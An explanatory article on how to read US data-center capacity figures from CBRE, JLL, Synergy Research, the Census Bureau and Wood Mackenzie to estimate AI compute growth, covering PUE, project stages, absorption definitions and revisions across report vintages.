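# Tracking US data-center capacity quarter by quarter to measure AI compute growth

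## What a gigawatt of data-center capacity means

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses large computer systems and the equipment to power and cool them. The industry measures its size by capacity, which is the most electrical power the site can draw, or will be able to draw when finished, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW). One gigawatt is roughly the average electricity use of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI computing power from public evidence. Analysts publish quarterly figures for new US capacity, and forecasters use them to gauge how fast the computing power available for AI ("AI compute") is growing. The figures are awkward to use because some cover projects that are only planned and others cover buildings that already draw power, but all are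 called "capacity".

### Why power, and why every quarter

Measuring data-center capacity in power began with the companies that rent out data-center space, which charge by the kilowatt of computer equipment per month. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) explains that floor space costs far less than the electrical and cooling equipment that supports a customer's servers.

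Forecasters of AI compute would rather count chips, but they use power capacity because the companies that buy chips mostly keep the numbers private. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, but outsiders have to guess at each customer's share. Meta gave a rare specific figure in January 2024, when it said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, but Epoch AI notes that Meta never confirmed whether it did. AI developers also disclose little about the chips they rent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore relies heavily on power capacity and spending as proxies for chip counts.

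Buildings are much harder to hide. Epoch AI checks satellite images for features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units outside the walls or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Local governments also publish permits, and utilities and grid operators publish at least totals for customers waiting to connect.

Official statistics are a poor substitute. Operators tell the utility their peak demand when they connect but follow no standard rules for reporting what they consume afterwards (Maksimov, *Information Is Power*, 2026). Most of the hyperscalers (companies with very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) publish one electricity total for the whole company, so Amazon's figure could include its grocery stores as well as its data centers. The federal energy statistics agency, the EIA,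 launched three voluntary pilot studies of data-center energy use only in March (EIA, 2026). An earlier pilot approached 50 facilities and got 9 replies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

The main national study of data-center electricity, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), came out in June 2026, but its historical data end in 2024. Quarterly capacity figures arrive much sooner. They can also include capacity that is not yet in use, since builders clear the ground a year or more before anyone switches on a chip.

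### IT power, facility power and peak PUE

Not all of a data center's power reaches its computers. IT power is the part of capacity that feeds servers, storage and networking. Facility power is IT power plus cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overhead. The ratio between them is the peak PUE (PUE stands for power usage effectiveness), so that

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

When Epoch AI has no better evidence about a site, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. A 1 GW facility can supply about 830 MW to IT equipment at a peak PUE of 1.2 (1,000 / 1.2), and about 710 MW at 1.4. Both would appear in a headline as "a gigawatt", but the first has room for about 17% more computing equipment of the same type.

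Real sites have similar ratios of facility power to IT power. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, Epoch AI put IT power at 206 MW and facility power at 288 MW in March 2026, a ratio of 1.4. Across the 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers, most of them in the United States, IT power totals 15.7 GW and facility power totals 20.4 GW, a ratio of about 1.3.

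Companies advertise ordinary PUE, which compares energy used over a period, often a year, while peak PUE compares maximum power. Peak PUE tends to be a little higher because the site needs enough power for cooling on hot summer days. Google averaged an ordinary PUE of 1.09 in 2025. Applying that figure to a 1 GW Google facility would give about 920 MW of IT power, compared with 830 MW using the 1.2 default.

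A more serious mistake is to convert a figure that already counts only IT power, since dividing it by 1.4 understates IT capacity by 29%. Sources define "power capacity" differently. In Smith and colleagues' glossary, it means the power a data center can supply to servers and other IT equipment. *Data Centers 101*, from the industry-tracking firm TeleGeography, uses it to mean all the utility power allocated to the site. Grid connection requests are larger than either measure because applicants add a design margin to the facility's total power needs.

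### Capacity is not energy

Capacity is the maximum rate at which a facility can use energy. A facility that drew its full 1 GW for every hour of a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), but practically none does. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity for the sites it covers, because of idle time and maintenance. For 1 GW, that is roughly 5 to 7 TWh a year. The percentage varies with the type of work. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave 50–60% as typical for cloud computing and over 80% for AI training.

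Academic studies mostly report energy, while the industry mostly reports capacity. In a conference talk, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith (2025) warned that converting between the two can be tricky. Smith and colleagues estimated that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of about 22 GW. The country's capacity was higher, because average load is always below the maximum. The size of the gap depends on what the computers were doing.

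Even the highest load a utility meters can fall far short of capacity. Blackwell (2026), who heads the data-center practice at Dominion Energy, the utility serving northern Virginia, reported that Dominion had contracts with data centers for 47 GW in July 2025. Their combined load at the grid's peak that year was 4 GW, and Dominion forecasts only 16.6 GW by 2046. Blackwell uses these figures to illustrate the gap between capacity and demand, but the comparison is only partly fair because 30.1 of the 47 GW are agreements to study a site, which don't commit anyone to building there. A better comparison is with the 9.8 GW under electric service agreements, which customers must sign before Dominion installs a meter, and which is still more than double the 4 GW peak.

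Capacity is usually a better starting point than energy use for estimating compute, because energy use falls when chips sit idle, even though the number of installed chips stays the same.

### Stock and flow

A stock is all the capacity that exists on a given date, and a flow is the capacity added over a period, such as a quarter. Both are measured in gigawatts, so a sentence like "US data centers reached 3 GW last quarter" could mean either.

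Stargate Abilene's stock of IT power was 206 MW in March 2026. Epoch AI put it at 824 MW later that year, so the flow, or capacity added between the two dates, was 618 MW. Subtracting two national totals gives the flow only if the publisher counted the same sites in the same way on both dates.

Total capacity (the stock) and the capacity added each quarter (the flow) also grow at different rates. Suppose a country has 20 GW and adds 2 GW in one quarter and 3 GW in the next. The flow rises by 50%, while the stock grows by 10% in the first quarter and a little under 14% in the second. Headlines about record additions describe the flow, but the amount of AI compute available depends on the stock.

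### The stages of a project

A data center passes through roughly seven stages: disclosed, permitted, contracted for power, under construction, energized, filled with chips, and in use. A tracker's pipeline is the total capacity of all projects on its list, whatever their stage, so it doesn't measure how much capacity has been switched on. Neither does a pipeline addition, which is the capacity that entered the list during the quarter.

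A project is **disclosed** when a company announces it, a newspaper finds it, or a grid operator receives a request to connect it. Disclosure is weak evidence that the project will be built. As of March 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had recently received 137 new requests totaling about 140 GW by 2036, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). This stage has no standard length, but one common step, an engineering study, takes 9 to 12 months at Dominion. A developer who controls a site and has an engineered plan can get the study by paying a $250,000 deposit, and remains free to walk away.

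Capacity counts as **permitted** when a local government has a building, water or air-quality permit on file for it. Air permits are the most useful because they list the backup diesel generators and the power of each. Operators have often sized those generators to carry the whole site at its peak, though Epoch AI finds this less and less true of the largest AI data centers. Local rules differ, so the permitting stage has no standard duration. The permit also doesn't always come first. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them.

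**Contracted for power.** At this stage, the developer takes on real costs. Blackwell explains that Dominion's construction agreement requires customers to put down deposits for equipment with long delivery times, and to repay what the utility has spent if they cancel. The site typically gets power three years after the equipment is ordered. Analysts call capacity under such an agreement a large-load commitment. In Texas, after 2026, ERCOT will include a large load in its forecast only if the customer has signed an interconnection agreement that meets state requirements (ERCOT, 2026). The national average wait for power is four years, according to the property firm JLL, as cited in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). Building power plants at the data center can shorten the wait. Stargate Abilene planned to use on-site gas first and a larger grid supply later.

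**Under construction.** Satellite images show cleared land, then walls and roofs, then cooling equipment. Building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, according to Lovely. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the very large AI sites Epoch AI maps take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. One outlier is xAI's first Colossus cluster, which was reportedly built in 122 days.

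**Energized** capacity is connected to power and can run equipment. The best evidence is a grid operator's approval or a measured load. Without those, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, and pushes the date back if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then. Those 150 days also cover interior work, racks and networking, so the estimate doesn't separate energization from the arrival of the first chips. Companies also use "operational" inconsistently in their announcements, some from the first draw of power and others from the day a computing cluster comes online.

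Outsiders have little evidence of which chips fill a building because they can't see inside. Epoch AI generally infers the type of chip from who owns the site and what was on sale shortly before, assuming a deployment lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its first use in a data center. It sometimes uses other clues, such as parked cars. At Abilene in March 2026, the third and fourth buildings looked complete, but fewer cars were parked outside them than outside the first two, and Epoch AI counted only two buildings as operational.

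**In use.** Metered load marks this stage. Of 9,042 MW of large loads approved to energize, ERCOT observed 3,883 MW in operation, based on the sum of each customer's highest draw in the month. (The slide dates the observation to March 2025, although the report is from March 2026.) Such a gap arises partly because new data centers increase their load gradually. Dominion expects them to reach full capacity in two to three years, down from the four to five that used to be typical, according to Bisnow's *Dominion Energy Will Connect 15 New Data Centers In Virginia This Year*.

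These durations overlap, so their sum overstates the total time. A developer can order electrical equipment, pour concrete and wait for the utility at the same time, and the slowest of the three determines the completion date. With a four-year wait for power and two years to build the shell, the slowest is often the utility. A large campus is also in several stages at once, with chips running in one building while another has no roof.

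### From a pipeline figure to AI compute

The resulting computing capacity is usually given in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance. This equals a chip fleet's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for one H100. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's data sheets normally list double the relevant speed, which applies only to calculations with many zeros that the chip can skip, so Epoch AI halves those figures first. H100e measures a theoretical maximum and doesn't account for memory, networking, or how busy the owner keeps the chips.

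With that unit, the path from a pipeline figure to compute is a product:

AI compute = pipeline capacity × share completed × share that is IT power × share used for AI × computing capacity per watt

The share completed depends on the date, since a project that will be finished in 2029 contributes nothing in 2027. The share that is IT power is 1 divided by the peak PUE. The share used for AI excludes capacity that runs websites, banking systems and ordinary cloud services. Computing capacity per watt, measured in H100e per watt of IT power, depends on the chips installed and changes with each generation.

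The factors to apply depend on the series. A count of energized capacity needs no discount for unfinished projects, a count of IT power needs none for overhead, and a list of only AI sites needs none for other uses. If the starting figure is a quarter's pipeline addition, multiplying it by these factors gives the compute those projects may deliver in later years, not the compute the country gained in that quarter.

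Errors in these factors matter less for estimates of compute growth than for estimates of its level. A factor that stays constant cancels out when one date is divided by another, so a forecaster who doesn't know what share of capacity serves AI can still estimate growth if that share is constant. If a factor changes, the capacity series alone will mislead. For example, if the pipeline doubles while the share completed falls by half, compute does not change. In estimates of the level, constant factors don't cancel, and errors in the same direction multiply. Setting each of the four factors 20% too high gives about twice the true amount of compute.

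## Choosing a capacity series

For the first half of 2026, analysts published US or North American capacity figures of 1.5, 7.5, 25, 45 and 66 GW. All five can be right because they cover different stages, places and owners.

Four publishers supply most of the regular figures. CBRE and JLL, which are rival property firms, both report twice a year. CBRE's latest edition is *State of the Market*. JLL's latest numbers were announced in *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026), and *North America Data Center Report* (Batson, 2026) explains what they cover. Synergy Research Group tracks the building plans of cloud companies and others, and its newest US total is in *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau estimates construction spending every month, in dollars.

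| | CBRE | JLL, from Steele and Batson | Synergy Research Group | U.S. Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How often** | Twice a year | Twice a year | Quarterly for subscribers, with occasional public totals | Monthly |
| **Stage** | Existing, under construction, newly occupied | Existing, under construction, completed, absorbed (mostly before it is built) | Planning through fit-out | Construction work, as spending |
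| **Places** | Eight US markets in the headline totals | United States and Canada | United States, from a worldwide list | United States |
| **Owners** | Landlords renting out large blocks of space | Landlords, and hyperscalers that own their sites | Hyperscalers, landlords and other companies with large sites | All |
| **Unit** | MW, without specifying IT or facility power | GW, without specifying IT or facility power | GW of IT power | Dollars at an annual rate |
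| **Latest figures** | 10.9 GW existing, 7.5 GW under construction, 1.5 GW net absorption (first half of 2026) | 66 GW under construction, 25 GW absorbed (first half of 2026) | 45 GW in the pipeline (July 2026) | $105 billion a year (October 2026) |
| **Main gaps** | Sites hyperscalers build for themselves; newer markets | No definition of absorption with the 25 GW | Smaller sites and longer-term plans | Servers; any measure of power |
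| **Publisher's interest** | Earns fees from leasing, sales and loans; also develops property | Earns fees from leasing and financing | Sells subscriptions to its data | None commercial |

For rented space, CBRE's and JLL's megawatt figures probably measure IT power, since landlords charge by the kilowatt of computer equipment. That reasoning doesn't apply to the sites hyperscalers own, which make up about half of JLL's existing capacity. A forecaster who needs facility power should calculate it with and without the peak PUE adjustment.

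The property firms have good data on private leases because they help arrange them, which also gives them a commercial interest in the market. That interest is more apparent in how they present the data than in their counts. Batson calls JLL's 1% vacancy rate "a powerful statistic that challenges bubble concerns". CBRE warns that less than six months of supply remains available, which gives tenants a reason to sign quickly. CBRE also has a stake as a builder through its subsidiary Trammell Crow, which MSCI, a firm that sells investment data, ranks among the top data-center developers of 2025 in *Capital Trends* (2026). Synergy's total is hard to check because its public announcements don't list the sites.

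### Two measures called absorption

CBRE and JLL both report "absorption", but JLL's figure for the first half of 2026 was 17 times as large as CBRE's. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) defines net absorption as newly occupied space minus newly vacated space, and puts it at 1,456 MW across eight markets. CBRE's other numbers fit that definition. Total capacity in those markets grew by about 2.7 GW in the year to mid-2026 while vacancy fell from 1.6% to 1.4%, so tenants must have taken about 2.7 GW of finished space over the year. It is plausible that they took 1.5 GW of that in the latest half.

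Steele reported 25 GW of absorption in North America without defining the term, but it can't mean finished space that tenants moved into. JLL counted 39 GW of existing capacity at the end of 2025, with only 1% vacant, so nearly all of the 25 GW would have had to come from new buildings. Developers completed only 9 GW in all of 2025.

JLL's *North America Data Center Report* from a year earlier (2025) is clearer. It attributes "virtually all absorption" to preleasing, in which tenants sign for space in buildings that developers haven't finished. Steele adds that tenants who secure space today are contracting for delivery in 2028.

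JLL's construction figures support the same reading. Committed capacity under construction rose from about 32 GW at the end of 2025 (92% of 35 GW) to about 63 GW six months later (95% of 66 GW). An increase that large makes 25 GW of new commitments in half a year believable. JLL counts a project as committed if it has a binding lease or if a hyperscaler is building it for its own use. It's unclear whether the 25 GW includes projects that hyperscalers are building for themselves.

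The 25 GW measures demand for capacity that will open over several years, so a forecaster shouldn't count it as growth in AI compute during the first half of 2026. CBRE's 1.5 GW is much closer to new usable capacity, though occupied space may not be in operation yet. CBRE reports that fitting out a site for a tenant now takes several months instead of weeks, and that converting an air-cooled building to liquid cooling can cause delays of more than six months.

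### What surveys of leased space leave out

The two firms also give different figures for capacity under construction, 7.5 GW from CBRE and 66 GW from JLL. Most of this gap comes from sites that hyperscalers build for themselves and sites outside the traditional markets.

CBRE's headline totals cover wholesale space, which landlords rent out in large blocks, so they leave out data centers that hyperscalers build for their own servers. Worldwide, almost 60% of hyperscale capacity is in data centers that the operators built and own, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. In North America, hyperscalers owned 20 of the 39 GW that JLL counted at the end of 2025, and 28 of the 66 GW under construction in mid-2026 is for owners' use.

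CBRE's eight primary markets are Northern Virginia, Atlanta, Dallas-Fort Worth, Phoenix, Chicago, Silicon Valley, the New York area and Hillsboro, Oregon. The firm also surveys secondary markets but leaves them out of its headline totals. Stargate Abilene, in West Texas, is outside all eight. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 824 MW, more than half of the 1,433 MW that CBRE counts in all of Dallas-Fort Worth. Steele puts existing and under-construction capacity in Texas at 26 GW.

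Construction is also moving further from the traditional markets. Synergy Research Group's *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland* (2026) reports that Texas and the Midwest had 33% of operating US hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025 but 53% of the capacity in the pipeline.

These two omissions are enough to bring the construction totals close together:

1. JLL has 66 GW under construction, of which 77% is in what it calls frontier markets. That leaves 15.2 GW in mature markets.
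2. Owners will occupy 28 of the 66 GW, or 42%. If the share is the same in mature markets, 8.7 GW there is for rent.
3. CBRE counts 7.5 GW.

For the end of 2025, JLL's figure is 35 GW, with 64% in frontier markets and 40% for owners' use. The same calculation gives 7.6 GW, compared with CBRE's 6.0 GW. For mid-2026, the calculation reduces a ninefold difference to 17%. The match is partly luck, since JLL's mature markets aren't exactly CBRE's eight. Hyperscalers may also build for themselves more often in frontier markets, in which case more than 8.7 GW of the mature-market total would be for rent.

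The difference in coverage affects measured growth as well as the level of capacity. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, capacity under construction rose by 25% in CBRE's series and by 89% in JLL's, so CBRE's total went from 17% of JLL's to 11%. Scaling up CBRE's figures by a fixed multiple would have missed most of the increase that JLL reports, although some of that increase could be sites JLL had not found before.

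JLL and CBRE report different figures even when their coverage is similar. In the first half of 2025, when JLL's main figures, like CBRE's, covered only rented space, JLL put absorption in Northern Virginia at 647 MW and CBRE put it at 538.6 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *Two Lenses on One Market*. In Atlanta, JLL's figure was the lower one. It had 1,112 MW under construction there in mid-2025, while CBRE's later figures imply about 1,890 MW.

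Some projects don't fit neatly into either ownership category. Meta is overseeing construction of its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, but MSCI reports that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital will hold 80% of it. One tracker could reasonably list Hyperion as self-built and another as leased.

### Capacity under construction and capacity planned

An under-construction total rises when projects start construction and falls when they finish, so it can drop while the industry is growing fast. CBRE's total fell from 6.35 GW at the end of 2024 to 5.24 GW in mid-2025, according to GlobeSt's *Data center vacancy hits record low despite sharp growth in development* (2025). GlobeSt calls this total the "pipeline", although it excludes projects that are only planned. The total recovered to 5.99 GW at the end of 2025 and reached a record 7.48 GW in mid-2026.

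CBRE's under-construction total fell by 6% over 2025, while existing capacity in the same markets grew by 36%, according to its *Fast-Growing North American Data Center Market Set Records in 2025* (2026). The construction total fell partly because finished buildings moved into the existing stock, and partly because, according to CBRE, power-related delays held back new projects late in the year.

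To estimate how much work actually started, a forecaster can add completions back:

construction starts ≈ change in capacity under construction + capacity completed

From mid-2025 to mid-2026, capacity under construction in CBRE's eight markets rose by 2.2 GW and existing capacity rose by 2.7 GW, so developers started roughly 5 GW, before accounting for cancellations and revisions. MSCI, which also leaves out self-builds but covers the whole country, counted more than 12 GW of starts in 2025. The two periods overlap by only six months, but the comparison suggests that more than half of the leased capacity now being started is outside CBRE's markets.

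Synergy's series includes projects at an earlier stage of planning. Haranas (2026) reports in *US Data Center Capacity Will ‘Double’ Despite ‘Local’ Concerns* that Synergy's US pipeline of about 45 GW of IT power is spread over more than 700 facilities. Seven hyperscalers account for much of the growth, and another 67 companies are building large sites. In *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking*, Synergy Research Group describes the hyperscale sites on its worldwide list as being in planning, development or fit-out.

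Synergy's 45 GW is smaller than JLL's 66 GW, even though Synergy's list includes planned sites and JLL's covers only sites under construction. Different units may explain part of the gap. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 45 GW of IT power corresponds to 54 to 63 GW of facility power, which would be the fairer comparison if JLL counts facility power. JLL's total also includes Canada. But these adjustments only bring the two figures level, and Synergy's should be larger.

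The remaining difference probably comes from how the two firms count projects. Synergy includes its "firm pipeline" but leaves out longer-term plans. JLL may count a campus's full planned capacity as soon as work begins on the first building. Outsiders would need both site lists to confirm this. Without them, 45 GW is the more cautious figure for what developers will add over the next few years, and a forecaster who uses 66 GW should assume that much of it is at an early stage.

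Synergy's national total is also more reliable than its regional figures. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that local problems may force companies to move planned sites, with little effect on overall US growth.

### Spending as a check on building

The Census Bureau's figures cover leased and self-built sites in old and new markets, and the bureau has no commercial interest in them. However, they measure construction spending in dollars and exclude the servers and racks inside the buildings (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*).

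That $85 billion pace, reported in early October, was 73% above the level a year earlier. Two monthly releases later, the pace had reached $105.19 billion, according to Peck (2026) in *Data center boom stays red-hot*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) reports a 94% increase over October 2025.

These are seasonally adjusted annual rates, meaning what a year's spending would be if every month matched the latest one. Builders spent about $8.8 billion in October. Because the bureau revises earlier months and its estimates have sampling error, it will take a few more months of data to tell whether the 24% jump in two releases is a new trend. Total US construction spending was 2.7% lower in September than a year earlier, so the jump isn't part of a general building boom.

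The dollars can be converted only roughly into gigawatts. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* gives an average cost of $14 million to $16 million per megawatt for the most demanding builds. At that price, $105 billion a year would pay for about 6.6 to 7.5 GW a year.

However, the method underestimates past completions. At the start of 2026 the spending rate was about $55 billion a year, enough to build 3.5 to 4 GW a year at the same prices, but JLL counted 9 GW of completions in North America in 2025. Canada's share of the 9 GW is unlikely to explain the difference. Either most data centers cost much less per megawatt than CBRE's range, or CBRE's range includes equipment that the Census figures leave out.

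The dollar series is more useful as a check on the speed of building. Suppose the 66 GW that JLL has under construction costs only $7.5 million per megawatt, half the midpoint of CBRE's range. Finishing it would take $495 billion, or nearly five years at October's rate of spending. Spending will probably keep rising and shorten that time, but this estimate is hard to reconcile with 66 GW opening soon. It fits better if most of that capacity is in projects that have only just broken ground.

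Growth in spending also overstates growth in capacity when costs rise. CBRE expects labor and materials to keep getting more expensive, and high-density AI equipment adds to the cost of each megawatt. The 94% increase is therefore more reliable as a sign of whether construction is growing than as a measure of how many megawatts are being built.

### When the publisher changes the method

JLL changed its method in the year-end 2025 edition. It added hyperscaler-owned capacity and more than 40 markets, and recalculated its historical series on the new basis. Older reports are still in circulation, and their figures can be mistaken for earlier points in the revised series.

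Steele wrote that absorption in the first half of 2026 was double the level of a year before, which implies about 12.5 GW for the first half of 2025. JLL's report from that time gives 2.2 GW. Absorption doubled under the current method, but comparing Steele's 2026 figure with the one in the old report would show it rising more than elevenfold.

| JLL, North America | Mid-2025 report | Year-end 2025 report | Apparent increase |
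|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing capacity** | 15.5 GW | 39 GW | 2.5 times |
| **Under construction** | 7.8 GW | 35 GW | 4.5 times |
| **Existing capacity in Columbus, Ohio** | 506 MW | 3,541 MW | 7 times |

In Columbus, new construction can be separated from the change in method. The later figure consists of 919 MW of leased capacity and 2,622 MW that hyperscalers own. Leased capacity, the only part the older report covered, grew by about 82%, consistent with JLL's remark that developers delivered more than 400 MW there in the second half of the year. The sevenfold increase comes mostly from hyperscaler sites that the old method left out.

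### Which series answers which question

CBRE's net absorption is the best measure of newly occupied space in the established rental markets, because it is clearly defined and refers to finished buildings. It is too narrow to represent the whole country.

JLL's current series is the best of the four for measuring the total stock of data centers because it includes both leased and hyperscaler-owned sites. It also includes Canada, which a forecaster should subtract where the regional figures allow it. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) gives a much higher figure of 64.4 GW of grid power supplied to US data centers in 2025, but that includes cryptocurrency mines. JLL's completions are its closest measure of capacity added in a period, and its absorption figure is useful only for judging demand several years ahead.

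Synergy's pipeline needs the least conversion to estimate the IT power that companies plan to add over the next few years, though it still has to be discounted for projects that are delayed or canceled. The Census series is the best one for tracking whether construction is speeding up or slowing down between the half-yearly reports.

None of the four series shows how many AI chips are running, though Epoch AI's database of individual sites comes closest. The research firm Wood Mackenzie tracks projects entering the pipeline each quarter, and utilities report the large-load commitments they have signed.

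Figures from different publishers should never be added. JLL's 66 GW and Synergy's 45 GW include many of the same projects, and CBRE's 7.5 GW is largely a subset of JLL's total. Adding different measures from one publisher can also count a project twice. For example, a building that a tenant preleased this spring may be in both JLL's absorption and its capacity under construction, and will be in completions when it opens. Existing capacity and capacity under construction don't overlap, but their sum, like Steele's 26 GW for Texas, is a possible future total.

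A growth rate should come from one publisher, one measure and, if possible, one edition of the report. If the publisher changes its method, the forecaster should take the whole history from the newest report. If that history isn't public, the series has to start at the change, even if that leaves only two or three data points.

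## Reading a quarterly change in the pipeline

In March 2026, the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie reported that developers had added 25 GW of data-center capacity to the US project pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before. In its next report, the firm put additions for the first quarter of 2026 at 36 GW and described this as a 19% fall. A 19% fall to 36 GW implies about 44 GW in the previous quarter, so both comparisons can be right only if the firm had raised its earlier figure of 25 GW.

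A revision that large can turn a rise into a fall, so a forecaster has to know which version of each figure a comparison uses.

### What Wood Mackenzie counts

*Reality bytes* defines the list as projects with disclosure, permitting, construction or commissioning (testing just before a site opens) activity since January 2023. A data center that opened in 2024 therefore qualifies and, under this definition, stays on the list. The total is cumulative and includes some capacity that is already running, but it leaves out older data centers with no activity since January 2023, so it measures neither the country's existing capacity nor the amount left to build.

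Entries range from single buildings to multi-gigawatt campuses, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2025). Hertz-Shargel notes that only the first phases of the huge sites in Wyoming and New Mexico are under development, which suggests that large campuses enter the pipeline at their full planned size.

Some press reports mistook the quarterly pipeline additions for construction. Construction Owners' *Data center boom hits late 2025 slowdown* reported the 25 GW as an addition by "U.S. data center construction". But JLL counted only 9 GW of completions in all of North America in 2025, so developers can't have built 25 GW in three months.

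Wood Mackenzie's *Data center pipeline capacity exceeds 92 GW by end of 2024* gives a baseline from before the recent swings. The pipeline grew from 5 GW at the start of 2023 to more than 92 GW two years later. By the last quarter of 2024, developers were adding 7 GW a month, or about 21 GW a quarter, and the monthly figure was rising by 227 MW each month. If that linear trend had continued, they would have added about 27 GW in the third quarter of 2025, 29 GW in the fourth, and 31 GW in the first quarter of 2026.

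### How the same quarters changed from report to report

A vintage is a data series as it stood on one publication date. Wood Mackenzie's public summaries and press coverage of them provide three vintages for the quarters in dispute.

| Report | Added in Q3 2025 | Added in Q4 2025 | Added in Q1 2026 | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autumn 2025** | 45 GW | – | – | 245 GW (mid-October 2025) |
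| **March 2026** | about 49 GW | 25 GW | – | 241 GW (end of 2025) |
| **Next report, on Q1 2026** | more than 60 GW | about 44 GW (implied) | 36 GW | 331 GW |

The autumn figures are from Hertz-Shargel's *‘Access to power’ has become ‘access to energy’*. The March total and the 25 GW are from Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025*, and the 49 GW is from Uptime Intelligence's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026). The 36 GW, the 19% fall and the 331 GW are from Connelly's *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines*.

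Two simple calculations show how much changed between the March report and the next one:

Q4 2025 additions = 36 / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 44 GW

total at the end of 2025 = 331 − 36 = 295 GW

Both results are inferences, because Wood Mackenzie's public summaries don't state either number. Solar Builder's *U.S. data center development slows in Q1* supports the 44 GW figure. It reports that additions peaked at more than 60 GW in the third quarter of 2025, fell in the fourth and fell again in the first quarter of 2026. If that is right, the fourth-quarter figure must be between the first quarter's 36 GW and the peak, which rules out 25 GW.

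The figures Wood Mackenzie first published for the two quarters, 25 GW and then 36 GW, show a rise of 44%. Its revised series shows a fall of 19% for the same quarters.

The published total rose by 90 GW, from 241 GW in the March report to 331 GW in the next, but only 36 GW of that was new. The other 54 GW came from restating the total for the end of 2025. The restatement would be larger if some projects left the list in early 2026, and a few gigawatts smaller if the 331 GW includes projects from April. A forecaster who subtracted one published total from the other would have overstated the quarter's additions by a factor of 2.5.

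Wood Mackenzie added about 19 of the 54 GW to the fourth quarter, at least 11 GW to the third, and at most 24 GW to everything earlier. These revisions raised the fourth quarter by about 78%, the third by at least 22%, and all earlier capacity by at most 14%. A wider definition of what counts as a project would probably have raised old and recent quarters by more similar percentages. One would expect smaller revisions to older quarters if the firm keeps finding projects some months after their developers disclosed them.

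Late discovery can't explain the change between the autumn and March reports, though. The list stood at 245 GW in mid-October, and most of the 25 GW added in the fourth quarter should have come on top of that. Instead, the year-end total was 241 GW, so projects leaving the list or shrinking must have removed roughly 25 GW. Planned capacity outside Texas fell from 178 GW to 161 GW, while capacity in Texas rose from 67 GW to about 80 GW.

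Much of that capacity may have reappeared in the following report. If no projects were dropped, the March report implies a total of 216 GW at the end of September 2025, while the following report implies about 251 GW, close to the original autumn figure. The March report, which started the talk of a slowdown, could therefore be the outlier. Large withdrawals in late 2025 would also fit the numbers.

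Wood Mackenzie's public summaries don't explain any of this. Connelly compares the first quarter with the fourth without mentioning that the firm had originally put the fourth quarter at 25 GW.

### The 434 GW total

A still larger total appeared in autumn 2026 in *Welcome to the biggest power build-out since WWII*, an advertisement that Reuters's marketing studio, Reuters Plus, produced for Wood Mackenzie. The advertisement gives "cumulative disclosed capacity" as 331 GW and, a few lines later, "total tracked disclosures" as 434 GW, without explaining the 103 GW difference.

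The 434 GW is probably from a later edition of the pipeline report, and the 331 GW left over from the edition covering the first quarter. The article says 67% of projects are past permitting and 63% are under active development, whereas Connelly gave 53% and 43%, so the two totals seem to belong to different sets of statistics. If Wood Mackenzie had only widened its definition to include vaguer plans, the share under active development would more likely have fallen.

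It's unclear how much of the 103 GW is new, because Wood Mackenzie doesn't appear to have publicly released quarterly additions for the second or third quarter of 2026. If all 103 GW were added in one quarter, that quarter would far exceed the record of 60-odd GW. Over two quarters, the average would be about 52 GW. But revisions made up 60% of the previous increase between published totals (54 of 90 GW), and at the same ratio only about 41 GW of the 103 GW would be new. Given that range, the 434 GW figure isn't enough to tell whether additions sped up or slowed down after March.

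### Why quarterly additions swing

The largest projects are big enough to move a national total. Hertz-Shargel's examples from 2025 include two 5 GW campuses in Texas: Pacifico Energy's GW Ranch and a site that FO Permian plans in Midland County. Suppose developers would have added 40 GW to the pipeline in each of two quarters, but they announce two 5 GW projects a few weeks early, in the first quarter instead of the second. The totals become 50 GW and 30 GW, and the press reports a 40% drop. State figures are even more sensitive. New Mexico was among the fastest-growing states in late 2025 because of one speculative project by New Era Energy & Digital in Lea County.

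These very large projects are also a growing part of the list. In autumn 2025, projects with their own power plants made up 10% of entries but 34% of capacity, so they averaged more than four times the size of the rest. By the end of the year, new developers with a few massive projects, mostly in the South and Southwest, accounted for 39% of the pipeline, or about 94 GW. That is nearly four times the 25 GW that Wood Mackenzie first reported for the fourth quarter.

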